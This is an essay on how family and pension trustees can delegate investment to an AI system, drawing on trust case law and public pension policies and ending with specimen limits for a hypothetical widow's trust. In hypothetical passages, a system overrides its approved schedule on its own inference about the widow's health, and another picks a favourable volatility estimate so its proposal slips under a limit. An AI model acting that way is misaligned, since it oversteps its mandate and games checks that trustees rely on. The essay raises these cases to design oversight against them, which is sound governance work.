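Suppose an AI system proposes to move the widow's trust from 60% shares and 40% bonds to 30% shares and 70% bonds. The last row of the table assumes that the trust pays out all its income, rebalances every year and earns exactly the expected returns.

| | 60/40 | 30/70 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected income in the first year | $280,000 | $340,000 |
| Expected growth in the first year | $300,000 | $150,000 |
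| Total expected return | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Volatility | 10.4% | 7.0% |
| Expected capital after 15 years | $15.6 million | $12.5 million |

The system could accurately describe this as cutting volatility by a third, but the change would also give the widow an extra $60,000 in the first year and cost her children $150,000 of expected growth. Over 15 years, she would receive about $460,000 more, and the capital would end up about $3.1 million smaller. If prices rose by 2% a year, the capital would slowly lose buying power under the new mix, whereas it would keep it under the old one.

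Even the widow might not prefer the new mix. By about the fifteenth year, the old mix would pay her more because its income would come from a larger fund, so whether the change helps her depends partly on how long she lives.

English courts expect trustees to consider both sides of this table. In *Cowan v Scargill and Others* (1984), half the trustees of the mineworkers' pension scheme, among them the union leader Arthur Scargill, had blocked an investment plan that included more overseas investment and holdings in energy companies that competed with coal, both contrary to union policy. Sir Robert Megarry held that trustees must put aside their personal views and act in the best interests of present and future beneficiaries, treating different classes of them impartially. They must aim for the best return in relation to the risks, and consider both income and capital growth. By the same reasoning,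 a software company's preference for cautious portfolios does not justify choosing 30/70.

But "best interests" cannot settle a conflict between the beneficiaries. *The shortform best interests duty* warns advisers against using the phrase and describes a 2015 decision that there is no separate duty to act in beneficiaries' best interests. It suggests asking whether trustees have used their powers for proper purposes. That question is more useful for the widow's trust, which exists to support her and then pass on the capital, but the trustees must still decide how much support is enough.

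In *Nestle*, Lord Justice Staughton acknowledged that a fair balance is sometimes hard to find. He thought the trustees could favor income a little while Miss Nestle's uncle George was alive, partly because she would have received nothing from George's share if he had left a child. Nobody could derive that preference from market data, and another careful trustee might not have adopted it.

This is a better reason than the yardstick for keeping the decision with the trustees, because they owe the duty of impartiality. But it doesn't apply to every trust. Where one person will receive both the income and the capital, there may be no one to be impartial between. Charities have no beneficiaries in the ordinary sense, as the High Court noted, and the trustees in that case were willing to spend from either income or capital. They still had to choose between grants now and grants later, which is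 a similar problem, except that no particular person is in a position to complain about the choice.

### What the trustees know about the family

According to Staughton, trustees may lean towards income if the person who receives it is poor and the person who will take the capital is already rich, but they should verify this first.

The bank in *Nestle* had not done so. Miss Nestle's father, John, moved to Cyprus in 1969 and kept pressing the bank to sell shares and buy British government bonds, whose income he could receive free of British tax. He was well off, with £330,000 of investments in Guernsey and an English estate of about £250,000 when he died, but the bank never asked about his wealth. Dillon thought it would have received "a dusty answer" if it had asked.

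Human trustees do not always know the family whose trust they manage, and the trustee in *Nestle* did not. A system with access to the widow's pension statements and medical bills might assess her finances more accurately than a trustee who visits once a year. Lawyers and trustees often argue that software cannot set objectives because it does not know the family, but to the extent that the problem is missing information, trustees can supply it.

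Verification is harder. Beneficiaries have reasons to exaggerate their needs or hide their wealth, and John got part of what he wanted by persisting. A system that treated a message from the widow's son as fact would be easier to manipulate than the bank was. Trustees can reduce that risk by letting the system collect facts and point out gaps, while a person confirms anything that would change the objectives. Trustees must also decide what the facts imply. If the widow becomes seriously ill, she may need more income for her care, or she may need income for fewer years.

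### Who answers for the choice

Pension trustees are legally accountable for a scheme's decisions even when they delegate tasks to an administrator, as Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explained in its summary of The Pensions Regulator's AI plan. This accountability does not by itself mean that trustees must take the important decisions personally, because they are also accountable when a manager chooses every share.

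Studer (2016) gives a better reason, which is that people who hold a discretionary power as trustees must consider from time to time whether to use it, and must reach a genuine and independent conclusion. If the widow's trustees let a system revise the objectives automatically, they may never consider whether to change them.

Trustees who reason badly are not always liable. In *Cowan v Scargill and Others*, Megarry said that trustees who decide on completely wrong grounds should not be liable if good reasons for the decision emerge later. The Court of Appeal applied this to the bank's decision in 1959 about how to invest money from the sale of the family house. Its brokers recommended shares, but it bought bonds, apparently because it misunderstood its powers. The judges thought the choice was defensible anyway, because more than 75% of the fund was already in shares. Trustees who adopted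 a system's objective without thinking might escape liability in the same way.

That leaves the beneficiaries poorly protected, as Miss Nestle's case shows. She inherited £269,203 in 1986 from a fund that had been worth about £50,000 in 1922. Prices had risen twentyfold, so it would have taken £1 million to match the original value. Staughton refused to believe that the bank had reviewed the investments regularly before 1959, because it could produce no documents showing that it had. For the later years, Dillon described weak management, with much correspondence but "no one clearly having the responsibility to make decisions". She still lost her case, because she could not prove that a breach of trust had caused a loss.

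If a lawsuit 60 years later is unlikely to put things right, the beneficiaries depend on someone making a proper decision at the time. Having a named trustee write down the reason for the decision is a modest safeguard that the Nestle family lacked.

Deciding properly also helps protect trustees. In *Butler-Sloss*, the High Court said that charity trustees who balance the relevant factors and adopt a reasonable and proportionate policy have done their duty, even if the court would have chosen differently. The Charity Commission accepted this in full in its *Update on investment guidance following Butler-Sloss case*, which it has since replaced with new guidance. The principle concerns charities and non-financial considerations, but family trustees could reasonably hope for similar latitude. They would have trouble claiming it if their only evidence that they had balanced the factors was a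 policy produced by the system.

### Trustees who sign what consultants draft

Many trustees don't write their own objectives. A consultant drafts them, and the trustees ask a few questions and sign. It may therefore seem pretentious to insist that trustees, rather than an AI system, set the objectives.

It is hard to measure how far trustees exercise their own judgement when they use AI. *AI Adoption and Strategy in Public Pension Administration*, a brief from NCPERS, an American association of public pension funds, drew on a 2026 survey of 33 senior pension professionals. In it, 96% described human judgement as the primary driver of decisions where AI is used. But these are self-reports, and a trustee who approves every recommendation without examining it would probably give the same answer.

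The *Butler-Sloss* trustees relied heavily on consultants but made the decisions themselves. WREN, an investment office, helped them draft the policy. On May 1, 2020, Cazenove presented a portfolio that complied with the draft, but trustees of the larger charity thought it held too much in the shares of individual companies and sent it back. They asked for a 50% limit on such holdings and more money in green and sustainable funds. Cazenove returned with three options, and the trustees preferred the one with the highest costs and volatility, which also earned more of its revenue from green business. A program that chose the cheapest or least volatile compliant portfolio would have picked a different one.

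As *Ethical Investment by Charity Trustees* notes, the court confirmed that the charities could adopt the policy even though it might reduce their returns. The trustees were unusually well advised and expected a judge to read their minutes, so the case shows what trustees can do with a consultant's draft rather than what they normally do.

The objection is a fair criticism of many trustees, but it is a poor reason to let a system set the objectives, because that would remove the last person with a duty to object. It would be better to make rubber-stamping harder. The trustees could require every proposal to include at least two options, with the effect on each beneficiary in dollars, and write down why they rejected the others. A retired teacher may struggle with a page on optimization methods, but can understand that one investment mix pays the widow $60,000 more and leaves her children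 $150,000 less.

### Rules that change the mix automatically

Many pension funds move savers from shares into bonds as they approach retirement. The level of risk changes every year without trustees meeting to approve each change. This suggests that trustees need not reserve decisions about changes in risk for themselves.

In these funds, though, someone approved the whole schedule at the start. The widow's trustees could do the same with a written schedule that keeps shares at 60% of the trust until she is 80, then cuts them by two percentage points a year until they reach 50% when she is 85. The schedule fixes the mix for every date, and the trustees can see its effects before they sign. With the trust at $10 million, each step adds $4,000 to her expected yearly income and takes $10,000 from expected growth. A system that makes these changes is therefore carrying out the trustees' decision.

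Now suppose the system sees invoices from a clinic, infers that the widow is ill, and moves to 50% shares five years early. The trust ends up with a mix the trustees had approved, but the system has decided that her circumstances have changed and that she should have more income as a result. The trustees foresaw neither, so the system should have proposed the change to them instead of making it.

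A change is foreseen in writing if it meets three conditions:

- the written rule determines the new mix
- someone outside the system can check the fact that triggers the change
- the trustees considered the effect on each beneficiary when they adopted the rule.

Some rules meet these conditions only in part. For example, the trustees might let the system hold anywhere from 50% to 60% in shares, depending on its own forecast of volatility. The rule is in writing, but the system produces the forecast that triggers each change. The trustees should ask whether they would accept 50% for years on end, because the system might well keep the holding there. If so, the forecast is only a method of investing within a range they have approved. If not, the range is too wide.

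A schedule can also stay in force after the facts behind it have changed. After George Nestle died, the bank held government bonds for his widow, Elsie, that were exempt from British death duties as long as she was domiciled abroad. She lived in Malta at first but spent more and more time in England, where she died in 1982, and the tax authorities successfully claimed the duty. Staughton thought it would have been prudent to ask her to tell the bank if she planned to return. A preset rule should list the facts it relies on and name the person who will report a change in them.

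From about 1970 the bank had a preset rule of its own, under which it aimed to keep at least half of George's and John's funds in shares. The proportion fell below half in the crash of 1974, and over the 26 years to 1986 it averaged about 45%. The Court of Appeal found no breach of trust in this. Staughton questioned whether the bank should have bought shares during a crash merely to restore the proportion. A system with a strict 50% floor would have bought them. That might have turned out well for Miss Nestle, since British shares rose enormously between 1976 and 1986, but the court refused to judge the bank with hindsight. Trustees who automate such a rule should decide beforehand whether it applies in a crash and who may suspend it.

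### Where the objective ends and the method begins

It is often unclear whether a decision changes the objectives or only the way of pursuing them. In 1968, 77% of John Nestle's fund was in shares. After he moved to Cyprus, the bank gave in to some of his requests to switch into bonds and resisted others, and the proportion in shares gradually fell. Each switch could look like an ordinary investment decision, but together they changed how much his daughter was likely to receive from the fund. An AI system that trades every day could cause the same shift in a few months.

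Trustees can reserve decisions according to their effect. In the widow's trust, each percentage point moved from shares to bonds adds about $2,000 to her expected yearly income and takes $5,000 from expected growth. The delegation terms could let the system move the target mix by up to five points in total since the trustees last approved it, which would change her expected income by about $10,000 a year. A sixth point would need their approval, whether the system proposed all six at once or one a month. The five-point limit is arbitrary, but everyone can check whether the system has exceeded it.

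Exclusions need similar treatment, because a long enough list of companies to avoid can change the risk and return of the whole portfolio. In *Butler-Sloss*, Cazenove estimated that the new policy ruled out about 20% of possible investments. The Charity Commission's barrister argued that it ruled out more than half of all publicly traded companies, because it generally required an environmental and social rating in the top half. The trustees admitted that they could not calculate the financial cost. Because the effect was so uncertain, they were right to treat the exclusions as part of the policy and not leave them to the manager.

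### Could a system judge risk tolerance better?

People are not very good at saying how much risk they can tolerate. They may give one answer in a good year and another just after a crash, and trustees may mistake their own anxiety for the beneficiaries'. An AI system could ask the same questions every year, compare the answers with what the family spends, and flag inconsistencies. It might well produce a better estimate than the trustees, and that could be a good reason for someone investing their own savings to rely on it.

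The widow's trust has no single risk tolerance for a system to estimate. She may hate volatility, while her children, who expect to wait 15 years, may hardly mind it. Even if the system measured each person's preference perfectly, someone would have to decide how much each should count, given what the settlor wanted. The trustees should therefore treat the system's estimate as evidence and explain any departure from it in their record. If its estimates prove reliable over several years, the trustees could reasonably give them more weight. They should still not let the system rewrite its own instructions, because they would then have no independent standard for judging whether it remained reliable.

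Beneficiaries may also care who decides. Burges Salmon, which advises pension schemes on AI, and the administrator LPPA surveyed 1,690 pension scheme members (Burges Salmon, 2026). Only 2% were comfortable with AI making a decision about their pension without a person checking it, and 61% said they never would be. With human oversight before a decision took effect, nearly 23% would be comfortable now and just over 46% could be in the future.

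The questions concerned decisions about individual members, not the investment of a fund, so the answers are weak evidence of members' views on automating the choice of benchmarks or asset mixes. A member might object to software deciding her ill-health pension but not mind software rebalancing the scheme's shares. Members' reluctance also has limits when they consult the software themselves. Only 9% had used AI to look into pension topics, but about 58% of those who had either changed their pension as a result or would consider doing so.

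## How are limits written so that an automated system can be held to them?

Trustees have to turn their objectives into limits before a system starts trading. The wording they use for human managers is often too vague for this. A manager who is told to keep a portfolio sensibly diversified has a fair idea of what the client would object to, but a program needs a numerical limit, and so does anyone who later has to prove that the program broke its instructions.

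In its *Investment Policy Statement*, the Teachers' Retirement System of Oklahoma (2025) adopted the standard that investment objectives should be "unambiguous and measurable" and specified in advance. For a limit on an automated system, a practical version of this standard is that two people with the same data should always agree on whether the portfolio is within the limit. Besides the number, the trustees therefore have to state the formula, the source of the data, the time of the check, and what happens if the portfolio fails.

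### Hard limits, soft targets and referrals

The portfolio may not cross a hard limit, so the order system blocks any order that would take it past one. The system may miss a soft target if it reports and explains the miss. When the portfolio reaches a referral trigger, the system must stop and ask a person whether to continue.

The names used in investment policies are a poor guide to whether something is a hard limit or a soft target. Under CalPERS's *Public Employees’ Retirement Fund Investment Policy*, in force at California's state pension system since July 2026, the board's investment committee sets an "Active Risk Limit" on how far the portfolio may differ from a reference portfolio. If the portfolio exceeds it, staff notify the committee, explain the cause and discuss possible responses. This makes it a soft target, which is reasonable for a fund with large private holdings that it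 cannot sell in a week. But a programmer who took the word "limit" literally would build it as a hard limit.

Cash rules show how much the wording matters. The Oklahoma system's share managers should normally keep no more than 5% in cash, and must give written notice if they want to hold more for "an extended period", which could be a month or a year. The City of Atlanta Police Officers’ Pension Fund's *Statement of Investment Objectives, Policy and Guidelines* (2007) is more precise, requiring the fund's managers to get the board's consent to exceed 5% over a 90-day period. It is still unclear whether 5% is an average over the 90 days or a level that cash may never exceed.

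A hard limit also needs a separate program to enforce it, one that the AI system cannot alter. This program must check each order against the limit before the order reaches the broker, and reject any order that would breach it. If the limit appears only in a language model's written instructions, nothing stops a breach when the model makes a mistake.

That program must count orders that are still waiting to be carried out. Suppose the widow's $10 million trust holds 60% in shares, with a cap of 70%, and the system sends five orders at once, each to switch $300,000 from bonds to shares. Each order passes when checked alone, because it would take shares only to 63%, but the five together would take shares to 75%.

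### Breaches caused by a trade and by the market

Price changes can push a portfolio outside its limits even if the system blocks every order that would do so. Suppose the trust must keep between 50% and 70% of its assets in shares, and it holds $6 million of shares and $4 million of bonds. If share prices fall by 40% while bonds stay flat, the shares are worth $3.6 million, or 47.4% of the total. The trust is then below its 50% minimum although the system has made no trades.

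Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF (2024), issued a circular for investment funds with guidance on the distinction between passive and active breaches of investment rules. According to Elvinger Hoss Prussen's *Key takeaways from CSSF Circular 24/856 on the protection of investors*, a passive breach arises for reasons beyond the fund's control or from the exercise of subscription rights, while an active breach comes from something the fund did or failed to do. No tolerance applies, so breaking an investment rule by even a small amount counts as a breach.

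Clifford Chance's *CSSF Circular 24-856 on the Protection of Investors* (2024) explains that a breach caused by inaction counts as active if it was predictable and avoidable. Funds must report active breaches to the regulator, but not passive ones. They must also decide without delay how to remedy an active breach, although the time they have to carry out the remedy depends partly on what they own, as Ganado Advocates' *Reform of Circular CSSF 02/77 on NAV calculation errors and investment breaches* notes.

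These rules do not govern a family trust, but its trustees can borrow the distinction. Suppose shares are at 50.5% and the system is due to sell $150,000 of them next week to pay a tax bill. The sale will reduce shares to 49.7%, and this is an active breach because the system could have sold bonds instead. Trustees should ask for reports of both kinds of breach, since reporting costs them almost nothing, but should read them differently. If the hard limits work, no order should ever cause a breach, so even one active breach is evidence that a control has failed.

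If the program rejects every order that leaves the portfolio outside its range, then after a crash it will reject a $100,000 purchase of shares that raises them only from 47.4% to 48.7% of the portfolio. The system could then repair the breach only with one large order. A better rule allows any order that moves the portfolio towards the range without worsening another breach.

Limits can also be written to ignore market movements. The Georgia statute attached to the Atlanta policy tests whether an investment is eligible on the day the fund acquires it, and measures limits against the historical cost of the fund's assets. Measured this way, the widow's trust would still be 60% in shares after the crash. It would also be 60% in shares if share prices doubled, although shares would then make up 75% of its market value. A cost-based limit is easy to check and never forces a sale, but it controls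 only what the system buys, not the risk the beneficiaries end up with.

Under the Atlanta policy, if a company's market value falls below $75 million, the manager must sell the shares within 90 days or ask the board in writing for more time. A program can check the market value, track the deadline and refer any request for more time to the board.

### Asset classes

Investment policies usually give each asset class a target and a range. The *Investment Policy Statement* (2024) of SFERS, which serves San Francisco's public employees, sets a target of 32% for listed shares and a range of 20% to 45%. Even numerical limits like these can be ambiguous for an automated system.

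Atlanta's target for large American companies is 30%, with a range of 25% to 35%. The trustees "may" rebalance if the actual weight differs by "5% or more from the recommended target range". Taken literally, this sets the trigger at 40%, five percentage points above the top of the range. It could also mean 36.75%, which is 5% more than 35%, or 35%, which is five points above the target. Since the trustees only "may" act, they can settle the matter at a meeting, but an automated system would need one trigger and a definite response.

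The next question is what the percentage is a percentage of. The Oklahoma system allots 32.4% of its whole fund to American shares, but for rebalancing the target is 45.3%, because the calculation leaves out private assets. Both figures are correct. The system also counts short-term cash at its custodian as bonds for this purpose, and it takes market values from the custodian rather than from the managers. For the widow's trust the formula is:

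share weight = market value of shares ÷ market value of all the trust's investments

The trustees need to state whether the total used to calculate each asset class's weight includes a house or a family company. They should also assign every permitted security to a class themselves. A convertible bond, which its owner can exchange for shares, could be classed as either a bond or a share, so a system that may reclassify it can change the share weight without trading.

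Derivatives, contracts whose value depends on another asset, need their own rule because a small payment can buy a large exposure. CalPERS forbids using them to "avoid or subvert" investment limits. A court could apply that rule, but a program would have to infer intent. A program can more easily check the Oklahoma policy's rule that the face value of derivatives may not exceed the cash and securities available to back them. A trust that needs no derivatives can forbid them.

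The limits should specify how far to trade when a range is breached. The Oklahoma system generally moves an asset class back to the midpoint between its target and the nearest edge of its range, which costs less than returning to the target. In the crash example, the midpoint would be 55%, and the system would buy $580,000 of shares. Returning to the 60% target would require buying $960,000. Buying only $200,000 would bring the holding back to the edge of its range, but another small fall would then cause a new breach.

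### Diversification

The usual diversification limit caps the holding in any one company. Atlanta's cap is 5% of the share portfolio "either at cost or at market". Suppose a holding cost $250,000 in a portfolio that cost $5 million, and is now worth $400,000 in a portfolio worth $6 million. The holding is 5% of the portfolio at cost and 6.7% at market. The policy does not settle whether a holding must stay within the cap on both measures or only one.

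The Oklahoma cap is the greater of 7% of the portfolio and two percentage points above the company's weight in the benchmark. If a company makes up 6% of the index, the manager can hold 8%. Managers therefore don't have to avoid the largest companies, but the cap also rises as the market becomes more concentrated, so trustees who want a fixed ceiling need to add one.

A cap on each holding does not measure how concentrated the whole portfolio is. For that, trustees can use the effective number of holdings:

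effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squares of the weights)

Forty equal holdings give an effective number of 40. If ten holdings have 7% each and thirty have 1% each, every holding is within a 7% cap, but the squared weights add up to 0.052 and the effective number is about 19. The portfolio is about as concentrated as one with 19 equal holdings.

The trustees must also say what counts as a holding. A trust with 60% in one broad share fund and 40% in one broad bond fund has an effective number of 1.9 if each fund is one holding, although it may own thousands of securities through them. The program should use each fund's published list of securities to look through to the companies it owns, and combine different securities from the same company. Those lists are often weeks old, so the check is approximate. The trustees should say how old a list may be before the system has to stop buying the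 fund.

The formula does not measure whether the holdings rise and fall together, so twenty oil companies in equal amounts score as well as twenty companies from different industries. Atlanta's separate cap of 20% on any one industry would rule out the first portfolio. The cap works only if everyone uses the same industry classification, and the policy names one.

### Liquidity

Liquidity clauses tend to be the vaguest in an investment policy. CalPERS aims for a "sufficient liquidity profile" and defines high-quality liquid assets as those it can readily turn into cash "without incurring excessive costs". It leaves the details to procedures that its consultant oversees. Atlanta's board reviews its cash needs with its consultant at least once a year. A program could not accept or reject an order using either clause alone.

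CalPERS's policy also gives a list of liquid assets, and listed shares are on it. A program could check that an asset is on a list, but some listed shares hardly trade. A better test is how long the trust would need to sell without moving the price much:

days to sell = value of the holding ÷ (permitted share of daily trading × average value traded per day)

Suppose the system is about to put $600,000 into a listed small-company fund, which investors can sell only on the stock exchange. About $500,000 of the fund changes hands each day. If the trust's sales may be at most 20% of a day's trading, it can sell $100,000 a day, so the holding would take six days to sell. That breaks a five-day limit, which would allow a holding of at most $500,000.

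The 20% is an assumption, and it affects the result as much as the five-day limit does. At 25%, the same holding takes 4.8 days to sell and passes. The period used for the average also matters. After a week of heavy trading on a takeover rumor, a 20-day average can make a security look easier to sell than it usually is. The trustees could use the lower of the 20-day and 250-day averages, taken from the exchange rather than from the system's own estimate.

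The program should run this test before each purchase and again every day, because trading volume can fall sharply. If volume halves, a $500,000 holding that exactly met the limit will take ten days to sell. This is a passive breach, and selling at once would probably be the wrong response, since the holding has just become harder to sell. The system should stop buying and propose a timetable for getting back within the limit.

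Some funds are not traded on an exchange, because investors sell their units back to the manager. For these, the limit should be based on the notice period in the fund's documents and any power the manager has to suspend withdrawals.

### The benchmark

A benchmark clause should name an exact index. The Atlanta policy lets its board judge international managers against either of two named indices or another it considers appropriate. But the board assigns the index when it funds the manager, and only a specific board decision can change it, so each manager has only one benchmark at any time.

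The version of the index matters too. Many indices come in a price version, which leaves out dividends and interest, and a total-return version, which includes them. In the widow's trust, income is 2.8 percentage points of the 5.8% expected return, so a system that simply held the benchmark would appear to beat the price version by 2.8 points a year.

A benchmark can change over time and still be testable. The Oklahoma system cannot invest its full allocation to private assets immediately, so each quarter it moves the uninvested part of that allocation in the benchmark to listed shares and bonds. Its policy fixes the proportions in advance, so a manager cannot influence them.

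The limit itself is usually on tracking error, the measure that IPERS, Iowa's public pension system, uses for active risk. For a trust that holds only broad share and bond funds, the formula is:

tracking error = d × √(s² + b² − 2sbr)

Here d is the difference between the trust's share weight and the benchmark's, s and b are the volatilities of shares and bonds, and r is the correlation between them. Suppose the system proposes moving the trust from 60% shares and 40% bonds to 70/30. Then d is ten percentage points, and with the example's figures of 16% for s, 6% for b and 0.2 for r, the square root is 15.9%. Tracking error is 1.59%, so the proposal passes a 2% limit.

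No mix of the two funds within the 50% to 70% range could breach the 2% tracking-error limit, because that would take a shift of about 12.6 points from 60/40. The limit starts to matter when the system chooses individual shares. If its selection has a tracking error of 3% against the share index, the whole trust has a tracking error of 1.8% at a 60/40 mix, which passes. At 70/30, the selection and the change of mix together produce about 2.6%, assuming the two are unrelated, which fails. Tracking-error limits can also distort what a manager buys, but that is a separate problem from whether anyone can check them.

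The program needs a forecast of tracking error before each trade because the realized figure, which may differ, takes a year or more to appear. In 2025 CalPERS's staff recommended limiting active risk, as calculated by a model, to 4%. In a letter attached to CalPERS's *Asset Liability Management* (2025), its consultant Wilshire warned that the model's figure would differ from realized volatility, partly because valuations of private assets arrive late and move too smoothly. The widow's trust holds only listed securities, so the difference should be smaller, but the trustees should still compare the forecast with the result each year.

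### Risk tolerance, and the number behind the limit

The Oklahoma system asks its managers to keep risk at or below the benchmark's over a full market cycle, which is usually at least five years. An automated system could exceed the benchmark's risk for four years before anyone could establish a breach. The policy also doesn't specify which measure of risk to use.

Atlanta's policy does name a measure, but its wording mixes up volatility and beta. It calls for an "average volatility level (beta)" of 0.85 to 1.15 times the market's. Volatility measures how much a portfolio's returns vary overall, while beta measures how strongly they tend to move with the market. If the market's volatility is 16%, a portfolio with a beta of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the market has a volatility of 20%. It would meet the beta requirement despite being a quarter more volatile than the market.

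For the widow's trust, the trustees set a limit of 11% on volatility itself:

volatility = √(S²s² + B²b² + 2SBsbr)

S and B are the weights of shares and bonds, and the other letters are as before. For the benchmark mix of 60/40, the three terms under the square root are 92.2, 5.8 and 9.2 when the volatilities are in percentage points. They add up to 107.1, so volatility is 10.35%. For 70/30, the terms are 125.4, 3.2 and 8.1, and volatility is 11.69%. The proposal that was within the share range and the tracking-error limit therefore fails this one, so the program should block it.

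If the system is allowed to estimate the volatility of shares itself and puts it at 14% instead of 16%, the same 70/30 proposal has a calculated volatility of 10.31%. It then passes even though the widow and her children face the same risk as before, so whoever sets the estimate controls the limit.

The system could do this with a plausible estimate. In 2025, CalPERS surveyed 15 institutions for their long-term assumptions. Their estimates of the volatility of global shares ranged from 14.2% to 17.3%, with a midpoint of 16.5%. The table keeps the example's figures for bonds and correlation and changes only the estimate for shares.

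| Estimated volatility of shares | 60/40 mix | 70/30 mix | Does 70/30 pass the 11% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% (the system's estimate) | 9.19% | 10.31% | Yes |
| 14.2% (lowest in the survey) | 9.30% | 10.45% | Yes |
| 16% (the trustees' figure) | 10.35% | 11.69% | No |
| 16.5% (midpoint of the survey) | 10.64% | 12.04% | No |
| 17.3% (highest in the survey) | 11.11% | 12.59% | No |

The 14% estimate is just outside the survey's range, but the proposal passes with any estimate below about 15%. With an estimate at the top of the range, even the trustees' own benchmark would fail.

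Past data would not settle which estimate is right. If true volatility is 16%, an estimate from five years of monthly returns will typically be about 1.5 percentage points too high or too low, even if returns follow a bell curve. Two honest analysts could therefore disagree about whether the 70/30 portfolio is within the limit. If a system is allowed to choose among several respectable methods, it will usually be able to find one that lets its proposal pass.

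The simplest solution is for the trustees to write the inputs into the terms: 16% for shares, 6% for bonds and a correlation of 0.2. Anyone who checks the limit then gets the same answer. CalPERS's published figures allow the same kind of check. Its assumptions for global shares and Treasury bonds give a volatility of 12.3% for a 75/25 mix, and adding three points of unrelated active risk gives the 12.7% in its board paper.

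Fixed inputs do not respond when markets become more dangerous, so the trustees could add a second calculation with up-to-date estimates from an independent source. Exceeding its threshold should trigger a referral to the trustees, not a forced sale. If estimated share volatility jumped to 20% in a crash, the 60/40 mix would have a volatility of 12.7%, and a hard limit would force the system to sell shares after they had fallen. Elvinger Hoss Prussen's *UCITS treatment of breaches of UCITS global exposure limit* reports that the Luxembourg regulator also recognizes passive breaches of value-at-risk limits, which cap the loss that a fund should exceed only rarely.

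Trustees need at least one limit that relies only on market values, so the 70% cap on shares is worth keeping even though the volatility limit is currently stricter. With the trustees' inputs, any mix with more than about 64.9% in shares has a volatility above 11%, so the system never reaches the cap. But if someone lowers the estimate of share volatility to 14%, the volatility formula would allow almost 76% in shares, and only the cap would stop the system at 70%.

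### Who owns the limits

*When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an opinion article on the blog of CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, argues that when a system trades by itself, the important decision is how to design its limits rather than which trades to make. Risk limits, liquidity thresholds, exclusions and escalation triggers should therefore go through the same approval as the investment policy statement. The people who run the system should not have the authority to change its design, and no single team should be able to quietly give it more freedom.

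The article warns mainly of "governance drift", in which a team widens a parameter because people keep having to override the system, and never tightens it again. It cites Two Sigma, an investment firm that settled charges by American regulators for $90 million in January 2025, after a researcher had altered live trading models for nearly four years without adequate oversight. Although the case didn't involve a system loosening its own limits, it still supports the point about ownership, because someone could change the parameters without a proper check.

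The article offers no evidence that firms with this kind of approval do better, and a trustee could object that it requires a committee to decide technical settings. Some settings are technical, such as how the program splits an order, and the trustees need not approve those. But the volatility example shows that an input can matter as much as the limit that depends on it. The trustees of the widow's trust should therefore approve not only the limits but also the estimates of 16%, 6% and 0.2, the 20% share of daily trading, the classification of each security and the exact version of each index.

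CalPERS's committee replaced targets for each asset class with a reference portfolio and an active risk limit (*Total Fund Policy Review*, 2026). Staff develop and maintain the method for calculating active risk, and the outside consultant oversees it. CalPERS also gave two consultants, Wilshire and Meketa, additional oversight of the risk model. This is better than leaving the model to staff alone, although staff still maintain the measure the committee uses to limit them. CalPERS acknowledges in the policy that calculated active risk may change because the model's assumptions have changed.

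A simple safeguard is to run the same portfolio through the old and new assumptions and report both results. The trustees would then see that the new assumptions alone had lowered the portfolio's estimated volatility from 11.69% to 10.31%.

A retired teacher who is sole trustee has no risk department to do this. If a manager runs the system, the manager will probably own the risk model too. The trustee could still fix the inputs in the contract, take them once a year from a published survey such as CalPERS's, and ask the custodian or an accountant to run the formula, which for two funds fits in one spreadsheet cell.

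Wilshire was also concerned that combining many ranges into a single active risk figure may oversimplify. CalPERS's staff estimated that the old ranges for asset classes and other discretion added up to about 4.5% of active risk, so the recommended 4% was slightly tighter overall. But a single figure does not limit each asset class separately. CalPERS keeps other limits and has staff to interpret them. A family trust that gives a system only one combined limit would depend entirely on the model used to estimate active risk.

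### When limits conflict or the terms are silent

Rules that make sense separately can be impossible to meet together. If the trustees adopted the Oklahoma midpoint rule, the system would have to bring a share weight above 70% back to 65%. At 65%, the trust's volatility is 11.01%, so a system that followed the rebalancing rule exactly would still breach the volatility limit. Once someone notices the conflict, the trustees can fix it by choosing 64% instead.

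Other conflicts appear only when an input changes. At 20% share volatility, a 50/50 mix has a volatility of exactly 11%. If the trustees raised their estimate above 20%, no mix of the two funds with at least half in shares could meet the 11% limit. A human manager would telephone the trustees, but an automated system needs an instruction not to resolve the conflict by itself, because choosing which limit to relax means deciding how much risk the beneficiaries should bear.

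A mandate also needs a rule for investments it does not mention. The Oklahoma policy states that no list of forbidden investments can be complete, because the financial industry keeps inventing new ones. A manager who wants to buy something that the mandate neither allows nor forbids must therefore apply in writing for an exception, which can last up to three years. Loomis Sayles, one of the managers under the policy, has an exception until January 2027 to hold private securities that it receives when a borrower restructures its debts. A rule that covered only purchases would not apply to these securities, because the manager receives them without buying them.

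### Specimen terms for the widow's trust

The terms below are for a system that trades unattended in a short list of share and bond funds. Other trustees might choose different figures, and a lawyer would need to check the figures here against the trust document. The schedule sets the hard limits.

| Hard limit | Calculation and data | Response if the market causes a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Shares between 50% and 70% of the trust | Market values from the custodian at the last close | Trade back to between 55% and 64% within 20 business days; if share prices are 25% or more below their peak, ask the trustees first |
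| No company above 5% of the trust; effective number of share holdings at least 30 | Holdings of each fund, from lists no more than 60 days old | Stop buying; reduce the excess within 90 days |
| No more than five days to sell any holding | 20% of average daily trading, using the lower of the 20-day and 250-day averages from the exchange; notice period for unlisted funds | Stop buying; propose a timetable within five business days |
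| Tracking error at most 2% | The trustees' figures for each fund, against 60% in a named share index and 40% in a named bond index, both total-return | Trade back within 20 business days, subject to the same exception after a fall in share prices |
| Volatility at most 11% | The trustees' figures: 16% for shares, 6% for bonds, correlation 0.2 | Trade back within 20 business days, subject to the same exception |

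1. **Permission.** The system may buy only the funds on the trustees' list. It may not borrow, sell short or use derivatives.
2. **Checking.** A separate program, which the system cannot alter, tests every order against the schedule, together with all orders still waiting. It tests the whole portfolio again after each day's close.
3. **Blocking.** The program rejects any order that would cause a breach. It accepts an order that reduces an existing breach and makes no other breach worse.
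4. **Inputs.** Only the trustees may change a limit, an estimate, a benchmark or the classification of a fund. They record the reason, and the program reports the portfolio's results before and after the change.
5. **Soft targets.** The system aims for expected income of at least $270,000 over the coming year and cash of at least $140,000. If it misses either target, it reports the miss and the reason within five business days.
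6. **Referral.** The system asks the trustees before it moves the target mix more than five percentage points in total from the one they last approved. It also refers to them if an independent estimate puts the trust's current volatility above 13%.
7. **Missing data.** If a price, trading volume or list of holdings is missing or too old, the system does not buy the fund concerned. It tells the trustees the same day.
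8. **Conflict.** The law and the trust document come first, then the hard limits, then the soft targets. If the system cannot meet all the hard limits together, it stops trading, except to raise cash for payments that the trustees have already approved, and refers the conflict to them the same day. The program lets those sales through even during a breach, and the system chooses the ones that worsen it least.
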